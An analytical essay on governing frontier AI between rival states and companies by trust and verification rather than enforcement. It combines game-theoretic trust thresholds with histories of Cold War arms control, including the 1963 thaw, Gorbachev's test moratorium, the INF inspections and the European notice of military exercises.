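# Governing AI by Trust and Consensus Rather Than Enforcement: Mechanisms, Preconditions and Failures

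## What governing AI by trust would mean

Governing AI by trust means keeping advanced AI safe through agreements that states, companies and other parties honour because they expect each other to, with little or no power to punish violators. This applies mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. The two governments compete for military and economic position, and the companies compete for customers, researchers and money.

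A government can pass a law and fine a company that breaks it, but no authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China in that way. Any AI agreement between them will last only as long as both prefer to keep it, or as long as each can penalize the other for breaking it. Rival companies face a milder version of the same problem where no law binds them. A company that promises to test its models before release is making a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

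Governments have made similar agreements about nuclear weapons, biological weapons, military exercises and reactor safety, some with inspectors and some without. The results varied widely. Scholars still dispute whether a treaty needs penalties.

### What an agreement can rest on

Trust in this setting is one party's belief, held strongly enough to act on, that another would rather keep an agreement than exploit it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in a 2005 book quoted by Wheeler (2008), similarly defined it as a belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation". Trust does not require liking the other side, so a government can trust a hostile one about a single subject if it thinks it understands what the other government wants there.

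The United States and China could agree that no developer in either country will train a larger model until its current one has passed an agreed set of safety tests. If the two presidents only shake hands on this, the agreement rests entirely on trust.

Transparency means disclosing one's own capabilities, plans, test results or accidents, whether or not anyone can check them. For example, each government could publish the training runs its developers plan and the results of their tests. Each side would still have to take the other's word, but it would have more claims to compare with satellite images and spies' reports.

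Verification means checking, by inspection, sensors or data, whether a party is doing what it promised. Inspectors could visit the large data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more technical method, a processor added to each AI chip's package that could produce checkable reports of what the chip has been doing. These checks reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because each side still has to believe that it knows of all the other's chips and that nobody built a back door into the added processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals who can't rule out a back door might each supply overlapping parts of the device, so that neither has to trust the whole of it.

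Enforcement means punishing a party that breaks an agreement, through sanctions, loss of trade or force. In the example, the two states might agree that whichever of them carries out a forbidden training run will lose access to foreign chips or chip-making equipment. Enforcement needs some verification, because nobody can punish a breach they haven't noticed.

Consensus is a decision rule under which an agreement passes only if no participant formally objects. It has little to do with how the parties keep the agreement afterward. If thirty states choose the safety tests by consensus, none of them can later complain that the others forced the tests on it, but any one of them can block a test it dislikes. Aarne and Petrie encounter both effects when they ask who should approve new rules for their chips. A veto for every major power would mean that AI development goes ahead only with everyone's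 consent, but it would also let one power withhold its consent to extract concessions from the rest.

Real agreements mix trust with enforcement. An agreement with two inspections a year and no sanctions still leaves a lot to trust, because nobody is checking between inspections and it sets no consequence for any violation the inspectors find.

### Race pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work or move faster because a rival may finish first. It can affect even companies that are neither greedy nor reckless. Suppose a company thinks its new model needs six more months of testing but expects a competitor to release a similar model untested. If the company waits, the public gets the untested model anyway, and the company loses customers and perhaps its best researchers.

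At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it would be hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down. A month later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outran safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic explained in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

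A chief executive gives up nothing by saying such things, and believing "we would stop if they did" can make it more comfortable to continue. Dropping the pledge is better evidence because it caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but a company might do that either because race pressure forced it to or because it welcomed the excuse.

For states, the stakes are military as well as commercial. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe a feedback loop in which each actor that speeds up presses the others to do the same. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is their term for AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The loop also runs between companies and states. Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, so a company's chance to slow down may depend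 on an agreement that only governments can make.

### The choice between restraint and racing

The problem can be stated precisely as a game in which two parties each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race. The table gives the payoff to the party choosing the row.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

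In standard game theory notation, R (reward) is what each side gets when both hold back, and T (temptation) is the payoff for racing while the other holds back. P (punishment) is what each gets when both race, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for holding back while the other races.

Let q be the chance, in one party's opinion, that the other will hold back. On average, holding back brings it qR + (1 − q)S, and racing brings it qT + (1 − q)P. So holding back is better when

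q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this rearranges to

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the amount of trust the agreement needs. P − S is what a party loses by holding back against a racer, and R − T is what it loses by racing against someone who would have held back. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more trust the agreement needs.

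With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so a party should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If both come to see a mutual race as more dangerous, so that P falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.5/1.5, or one third, and each party can hold back with less trust in the other.

A more dangerous race also hurts the party that stays out of it. If we include that harm by subtracting 1 from every outcome in the first set of numbers where anyone races, we get T = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The threshold is again one third, this time because racing alone has become less attractive.

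If T is raised to 5 and the other numbers keep their original values, no amount of trust can satisfy the condition. A party certain of the other's restraint would still do better by racing, which gives it 5 rather than 4. If the other races, it also does better by racing, which gives it 1 rather than 0.

Verification can make trust workable in this case without any penalty. Suppose the other side has a one-half chance of catching the cheating in time for both to return to P. The cheat then gets 5 or 1 with equal chances, so T is worth 3. The party that held back gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, so S is worth 0.5. The threshold is (1 − 0.5)/((4 − 3) + (1 − 0.5)), which is one third.

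More generally, if the chance of catching a cheat in time is d, these payoffs require each side to believe that the other will show restraint with a probability of at least (1 − d)/3d. At d = 1/4 each side would need to be certain of the other, and below that no level of trust is enough. At d = 4/5 a probability of one in twelve is enough. Trust and verification can therefore substitute for each other over a wide range, but only if cheating is discovered early enough for the injured side to catch up. Finding a secret data centre after its model is finished does not change either side's payoffs.

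Aarne and Petrie build the same concern into a rule. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. The agreement is stable if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance that a race ends without catastrophe and by the chance that the first to cheat wins, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the cheat's chance of winning stays below 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance near one half. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, only slightly above one half.

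They also compare chips that only report what they do with chips that block forbidden training. A state that found a way around the block would gain more from cheating, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. With chips that only report, both sides keep large stocks of unrestricted chips and could immediately use all of them for forbidden training if the agreement collapsed.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

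The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is greater than R and P is greater than S, but both parties still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back. When R is greater than T and P is still greater than S, the game is a trust dilemma, which many game theorists call a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, meaning that neither party would want to switch alone. People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind.

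Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to have superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They then ask what else follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or that it would win wars.

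To be decisive, the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before it was finished. Its abilities would also have to grow extremely fast, or others would keep up, and faster growth leaves less time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of a system that can beat any army could also overpower their own government. A state that races alone therefore gains much less than it hoped. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs that, read so as to fit their argument, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. By the rule above, a state would have enough reason to hold back if it believed there was a one-in-nine chance that the other would too. That figure is not an estimate, since the numbers are only an illustration and the argument rests entirely on the gap between 10 and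 2.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this trade-off to be mild for superintelligence, which would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and that do little else. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

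The argument relies on enforcement more than its name suggests. T is lower partly because the other side might attack, and Katzke and Futerman write that the threat of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough". A state that holds back because it expects airstrikes is responding to a threat. That threat may well work, but the state isn't acting on trust as defined above.

A bigger difficulty is that R and T are opinions. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American government believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it considers that outcome no better than losing control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of China's restraint was above 90%. Any gain it expected from winning would raise that threshold.

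Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in a 2024 passage quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He calls any arms control in a tight race "extremely unstable", because a state that falls months behind could stay behind for good. A state that believes this and also expects to win safely has a T well above its R.

Abraham and colleagues work out when each side of this dispute is right. In their model, the country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still gets there first with some probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of disaster. The expected gain from accelerating, before subtracting c, is (½ − x)(A − B). When this gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma,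 and when it is smaller, restraint can be stable. With these payoffs, the rule above makes the trust required equal to the gain divided by c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, the gain is 2. If c is 8, each country needs to believe there is at least a one-quarter chance that the other will show restraint. If c is 4, the chance must be at least one half, and if c is 1, both race regardless.

According to the LessWrong post, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the two are equal in size, the risk has to reach 50%. The post adds that the type of game doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side. This is correct, but how bad losing would be still affects how much trust is needed. In the first worked example, lowering S from 0 to −2, so that holding back alone means subjection to the rival,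 leaves the game a trust dilemma but raises the trust threshold from one half to three quarters. Aschenbrenner's fear of being left behind can therefore wreck an agreement without making the race a prisoner's dilemma.

All of these calculations treat the two sides as equals, but the hardest cases are probably unequal. One side might have an 80% chance of winning outside any agreement. On Aarne and Petrie's figures, with winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to this leader and the agreement is worth 1, so it stays out. At a 20% risk, racing is worth 0.96, so it joins. The side that is behind could also offer concessions to make joining worth more to the leader.

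*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that choose a moratorium when they fear losing control enough. In one region of that model, the leader is willing to pause, but the country behind it races in the hope of overtaking it. This model and Aarne and Petrie's disagree about which side would resist a pause because they treat the lead differently. Aarne and Petrie's agreement fixes a rough balance of power, so the leader gives something up by signing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses together with its rival is still more likely to win. One of the first things the two sides would have to settle is therefore whether a real agreement would preserve the leader's advantage or remove it.

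### How trust is learned

Kydd's theory of reassurance starts from each side's uncertainty about which game the other thinks it is playing. A party may be benign, preferring mutual restraint to exploiting the other (R above T), or hostile, preferring exploitation. Each party knows its own type but not the other's. Trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign, which it revises by watching what the other does.

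A party's behaviour is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile party would have behaved differently. A costly signal meets this test because a party planning to cheat would lose too much by sending it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy parties can reassure each other this way if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A speech about AI safety reassures nobody, because a state planning to cheat could give one too. A state might convince others by shutting down its largest data centre, but even a benign state may not dare to do that.

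*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played it for money. Players were randomly paired for two rounds, and the stakes in the first were either smaller or larger than in the second. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited. A hostile player instead earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, with the other two amounts unchanged.

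Suppose each player starts out giving the other a one-third chance of being benign. With these payoffs, cooperation in a single round requires a chance of one half. But when there are two rounds, cooperating in the first can win the other player's cooperation in the second, which is worth about 22 cents on average to either type. If the two rounds have equal stakes, cooperating first costs a benign player about 11 cents on average and a hostile one about 33, so only the benign player gains by doing it. Cooperation therefore distinguishes the two types as long as the first round's stakes are between two thirds of the second's and twice as much. If they are lower, hostile players also gain by cooperating first, and if they are higher, even benign players lose by it.

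The experiment supported Kydd's mechanism but found it weaker than his theory predicts. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from benign players, so cooperating revealed little about a player. When the first round was worth double the second, nearly 85% did. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were in the middle, as the theory implies, but much less often than it predicts. They also cooperated less when initial trust was low, whereas Kydd had claimed that two benign states can always find suitable signals, however little they trust each other at first. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from foreign ministers, but Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured the theory, so the shortfall is hard to attribute to chance.

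Some philosophers would say that none of this is trust. Wheeler reports Martin Hollis's objection that trust requires people to give up chances to exploit others even when they would benefit, which purely self-interested people can't do. Kydd's benign party never has to give up such a chance, because it gains less from exploitation than from cooperation. So if a research breakthrough made racing alone far more attractive, trust of Kydd's kind would disappear as soon as the other side heard of the breakthrough.

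Reassurance also requires time and stakes that start small and grow, which an AI race may not allow. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive and end the game. Restraint is easier to sustain when the chance of AGI in each round is small, provided that steady development brings greater benefits than racing until AGI arrives. Governments that expect AGI within a year or two have few chances left to learn about each other.

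## How the United States and the Soviet Union built trust, 1963 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than forty years to learn about each other. For most of that time, each took the other's new weapons as proof of hostile plans and built more of its own. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reversing this process through what he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). Events in 1963 and from 1985 to 1988 followed his proposal closely enough to test it.

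### Osgood's scheme

Osgood designed GRIT for a standoff in which each government waits for the other to concede first. Without first striking a bargain, one of them announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to do something in return. It then carries out the concession whatever the reply. If the other side responds, the next concession can be riskier. If it doesn't, the concessions stay small but continue for a considerable time, even through a crisis elsewhere. Under Osgood's rules, several of which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, a government should also mix military steps with scientific, cultural and economic ones, and its rival should not be able to predict the next step.

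Osgood added the condition that no concession may weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A government that keeps this ability loses little if the other side exploits its first concessions, so it can begin with very little trust.

The same caution makes the steps less convincing, because a government planning to cheat could also make a small, safe concession. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, cooperation for low stakes revealed little about a player. Osgood relied on persistence and rising stakes to overcome this. Some steps are also hard to fake even though they require little sacrifice. One example, which Osgood gave in a 1961 talk to Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, was an early-warning system that worked in both directions (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, 1961). A country planning a surprise attack would not want to give its victim an alarm.

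### The thaw of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. He said the declaration was no substitute for a treaty but might help achieve one. The White House had hidden the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

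Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered production of strategic bombers to stop. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for direct messages in a crisis. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. Negotiators had been working toward a test ban for eight years.

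The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence the Kennedy experiment, but nobody had planned it as one. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech.

Neither side gave up much in the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962 and could go on testing underground. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how to check for them. In 1962 Kennedy, under pressure from his military chiefs, insisted on at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own hard-liners, would accept no more than two or three (von Hippel and Kurokawa, *Citizen Scientist*, 2019). So the treaty banned the kinds of test that each side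 could detect from outside the other's territory.

By autumn the thaw had stalled. In Etzioni's account, public hopes for further agreements were higher than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives of their own, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the new mood. Etzioni concludes that the experiment stopped because it was working too well. This explanation is convenient for a theory of this kind, but the evidence fits another equally well. The two sides may have run out of easy concessions and been unwilling to make harder ones.

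### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, little more than a year after arms talks between the superpowers had broken down. On 28 July he wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. Gorbachev renewed it several times, and the Soviet Union went nearly nineteen months without a test. The United States conducted more than twenty tests in that time, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a United Nations study of one-sided arms control measures.

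Gorbachev had announced that he would stop testing, invited a response and persisted without one, much as Osgood advised. Reagan thought it was mostly propaganda. He told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that joining them would prevent the United States from catching up. He had a point about the timing, because the Soviet programme of new strategic weapons was winding down while the American one, begun in 1981, was at its height. A Soviet leader with hostile plans could also have stopped testing at that moment, so stopping was weak evidence of good intentions. An AI company that proposes a pause just after finishing its largest training run would face the same doubt.

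Reagan's advisers also remembered an earlier moratorium on nuclear testing. Khrushchev stopped testing in 1958, President Eisenhower joined him five months later, and in 1961 Khrushchev abruptly started again. By 1985 Khrushchev was dead, but Jack Matlock, who later became Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many in the administration were still determined "never to be taken in again".

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made things worse. His letter reached Washington only a day before the Soviet news agency published the offer, which Matlock took as a sign that Moscow expected no agreement. The White House then did much the same, rushing out an invitation for Soviet experts to watch a nuclear test in Nevada so that the public would hear of it before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Osgood wanted initiatives to be public,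 but Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing them privately with the other side first, because a rival tends to treat a public surprise as a stunt.

Better manners would probably not have changed the result, because Reagan wanted to keep testing. In December 1985 he concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. Reagan's officials wanted new warheads for two types of missile, and nuclear explosions to power a proposed antimissile laser (von Hippel, 2013). In the game described earlier, Washington valued continued testing more than mutual restraint, so no amount of trust would have been enough. That makes the moratorium a poor test of GRIT, which can only work on a government that would like to stop if it felt safe. Moscow also had a strategic interest in limiting tests, and a Soviet paper for the 1986 summit in Reykjavik,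 Iceland, described how limits could hold back American weapons that the Soviets feared.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

American officials had also argued that nobody could verify a halt to underground tests, and they hinted that the Soviets were cheating with small explosions at their main test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that if the American government would not check the moratorium, private scientists might.

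Three Western organizations sent people to Moscow the following May to discuss it. The US Geological Survey needed the Reagan administration's permission and was not going to get it. An international group of parliamentarians could take part only if the United States stopped testing as well. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with no experience in seismology. On 28 May it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. It hired university seismologists to run them. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

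The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, before the Soviet leadership had decided whether to let it in. Hard-liners in the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed the project. After the meeting, Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there," according to his account, which von Hippel and Kurokawa relay.

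The stations stood 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site, so the Americans could listen for explosions without seeing anything secret. Opponents of a test ban had warned that the Soviets might mask a test with an earthquake. But the waves from a distant earthquake are mostly low in frequency, while an explosion also produces strong higher frequencies, so seismologists can find the blast by filtering out the low ones. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian recording in which a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan could be detected this way despite the noise of an earthquake near Alaska. After the team moved its instruments into boreholes 100 metres deep, the network could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

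The project also helped to settle repeated American accusations that the Soviets were exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty had set on underground tests. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a signal more than twice as large in Kazakhstan, and anyone who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada standard would overestimate them. In 1988 the two governments jointly measured a nuclear explosion at each site. Specialists from both countries then concluded that no test at Semipalatinsk had broken the limit, according to *The Soviet–American Project to Monitor Underground Nuclear Tests*, a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018). Both work at the institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, but they write that most of the results were already familiar to specialists. The experiment mattered because officials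 had been choosing whichever expert suited them, and a public demonstration made that harder.

The project quickly influenced Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the American seismologists arrived, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC reported that several moderate members had taken the project as a sign of changed Soviet attitudes. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate, and Congress did not force an end to American testing until 1992. The project did not sway the administration, which would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned station sites around the Nevada test site unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the American method for measuring yields. They did not start work there until 1988, almost two years after the Americans had started in Kazakhstan.

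This openness also depended on the host's permission. When the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, as the Associated Press' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported. The stations could confirm that the Soviets had stopped testing, but the agreement gave the Americans no right to measure the tests that followed. The two governments established that right in June 1990 with a new protocol to the 1974 treaty, which provided for on-site inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country.

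### What "trust, but verify" meant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it began in 1979, when NATO responded to new Soviet missiles by agreeing to station American ones in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both. Gorbachev refused deep nuclear cuts unless Reagan accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against missiles. The Reykjavik summit collapsed over this condition in October 1986. Gorbachev dropped it a few months later, and he and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

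By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Reagan often summed up his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". In practice, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, then sent inspectors to check the list it had received.

| Type of inspection | What the inspectors did | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Compared the missiles and equipment at listed sites with the declared numbers | July and August 1988 |
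| Elimination | Watched crews destroy the missiles | 1988–1991 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had ended its missile work | As each site closed |
| Short-notice | Returned to listed sites with little warning | 1988–2001 |
| Portal monitoring | Lived outside a missile plant and checked what left it | 1988–2001 |

According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to thirty American inspectors lived at the gates of a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, to carry out portal monitoring, and up to thirty Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Magna, Utah.

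The treaty relied mainly on verification, which left gaps. Inspectors went only to listed sites, so neither government could be certain that the other had no missiles hidden elsewhere. The treaty also did not require anyone to destroy the warheads. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that a Reagan administration official told the Senate that checking warhead destruction would be too intrusive. Both sides had to accept these gaps, but monitoring the missile plants made them less dangerous because a hidden force would have been hard to replace or enlarge.

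The inspections probably increased trust as well as reducing the need for it. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the American defence agency responsible for this work credited "growing trust" with helping the two countries dismantle weapons through changing political climates. The agency was praising its own programme, but thirteen years of visits did give each government a record of how the other behaved when it had the chance to obstruct.

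### The tanks

Gorbachev's most convincing unilateral step came in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each had more than 20,000 tanks facing the other across Germany, and Western governments feared that Soviet tanks would suddenly break through NATO's lines. The two alliances already notified each other of large exercises, but this could not remove that fear while the tanks stayed in place.

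The idea behind the withdrawal came partly from European and Soviet analysts of "nonoffensive defense". They wanted both armies to give up the equipment needed for an invasion and keep weapons that could stop one. Von Hippel and three of the Europeans wrote to Gorbachev in October 1987 to propose equal limits on tanks, strike aircraft and long-range artillery. Gorbachev replied a month later that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem".

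The withdrawal was much closer than the test moratorium to what Kydd's theory of reassurance calls a costly signal. A government that meant to invade Western Europe would not have removed thousands of the tanks it needed, and it could not have brought them back unseen. The Soviets could have ended the moratorium overnight. In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that required much deeper Soviet cuts and largely followed the 1987 letter.

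### Rival explanations

A common objection to this account, that the Soviet Union was running out of money and would have cut its forces anyway, is partly right. By 1991, in Bidgood and Revill's judgement, the dire state of Soviet finances may have persuaded reluctant advisers to accept nuclear cuts. The shortage of money also makes the tank withdrawal a weaker signal, since a hostile government that could no longer afford its army would shrink it too. But Moscow saved nothing by letting American seismologists into Kazakhstan or American inspectors into Votkinsk, so the wish for a cheaper army does not easily explain those offers.

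Others credit American pressure. Their best case is the INF Treaty, because the United States would have had little to trade without the missiles that NATO deployed from 1983. But the Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. Von Hippel points out that by the time Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence, Congress had confined the programme to research and it had begun to look less threatening. On this account, Moscow gave ground when one source of pressure eased. Von Hippel had campaigned against missile defence, so he isn't neutral, but the order of events supports him.

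Personal rapport is harder to assess, since a leader can believe the other is sincere without sharing his goal. Amramina and Pilipenko write that at Reykjavik Reagan accepted that Gorbachev was serious about ending nuclear tests but still refused to join the moratorium.

The strongest evidence that rapport mattered comes from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced large one-sided cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered within seven days with cuts of his own, and no treaty bound either side to them. Bush had known Gorbachev since 1985, and before announcing the cuts on television he sent someone to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. But by then both countries had finished modernizing their strategic weapons, both wanted to save money, and they had just cooperated during the Gulf War. Because so much had changed since 1985, nobody can say how much the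 friendship contributed.

Bidgood and Revill infer, from only three cases, that a fair amount of trust must already exist before a rival will read such signals correctly. If they are right, GRIT has a serious problem, because Osgood designed it for enemies, but it got its fastest response from two governments that had largely stopped being enemies.

Pressure and poverty probably explain much of why Moscow wanted agreements, but not why Washington came to believe that Moscow would keep them. The inspections and the tank withdrawal explain that better, because both gave American officials something they could check for themselves.

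### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new ground-launched cruise missile, and it repeated the charge every year until 2018. Russia denied it. Neither side still had the right to send inspectors, so the accusation rested on American intelligence that Washington was reluctant to publish in full. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. American officials had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles.

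Russia then declared that it would not deploy such missiles first. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that this promise somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, even though NATO did not reciprocate. Russia abandoned the promise in August 2025.

The treaty had survived the collapse of one of its two signatories, and it held for years after inspections ended. Its negotiators had provided for inspections only while the missiles were being destroyed and for the decade that followed. After that, the two governments could still take complaints to the joint Special Verification Commission, which met over the American accusation in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. Renewed inspections might not have resolved it either, since the old rules allowed visits only to listed sites, but they would have let each side check some of the other's claims. The treaty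 also set no penalty for a breach, and when the United States finally responded by withdrawing, it freed Russia from the ban as well.

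## Notice and observation of military exercises in Europe, 1975 to 2023

An army preparing to invade gathers troops, tanks and fuel near a border, much as it does for a large exercise. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both held exercises big enough to hide an attack. A government that saw the other side's forces gathering could put its own on alert, which might alarm the other side, or do nothing and risk a surprise attack. More than a decade before Gorbachev announced his tank withdrawal, the two alliances began trying to make exercises less frightening by announcing them.

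Advance notice is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that rivals take to reduce fear and misreading. It works by making unannounced gatherings of forces rare. Suppose a state holds twenty large exercises a year and has a 1% chance of attacking in any given year. Without notice, a neighbour that sees its tanks gathering should put the chance of an attack at about one in 2,000. If the state announces nineteen of the exercises and would never announce an attack, the chance for an unannounced gathering is about one in 100, so the neighbour can concentrate on that gathering and relax about the rest.

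These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out the possibility that an attacker announces its invasion force as an exercise. Notice therefore works much better when outsiders can go and look at the troops.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975 the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement with no legal force. Signatories were asked to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and in the Soviet Union the rule covered only a strip of territory 250 kilometres deep. Soviet diplomats insisted that giving notice be voluntary, although the whole document already was. Zdzislaw Lachowski, in his history of the measures for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls this "double voluntariness".

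The Soviet Union had reasons to want weak rules. The Warsaw Pact had more conventional forces in Europe than NATO, and strict limits would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to threaten its own restless allies. Soviet leaders had long treated inspection as spying, and in 1955 they denounced President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual surveillance flights on those grounds. NATO regarded the Helsinki conference as largely a Soviet project and included the measures partly to test Soviet goodwill. The two sides could agree on little more than voluntary notice.

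The notice system did little good in its first ten years. Warsaw Pact governments mostly obeyed the letter of the rules, but their notices were vague and they seldom invited NATO observers. In spring 1981, when Moscow was pressing Poland's government to change course, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish soil without notice, supposedly because they had fewer than the 25,000 troops that required it. That autumn the Soviet Union announced another manoeuvre but left out its name and size. About 100,000 troops apparently took part, somewhere in a zone roughly as large as Poland. Even a proper notice could serve as a threat, since the Poles learned from it that an army was coming.

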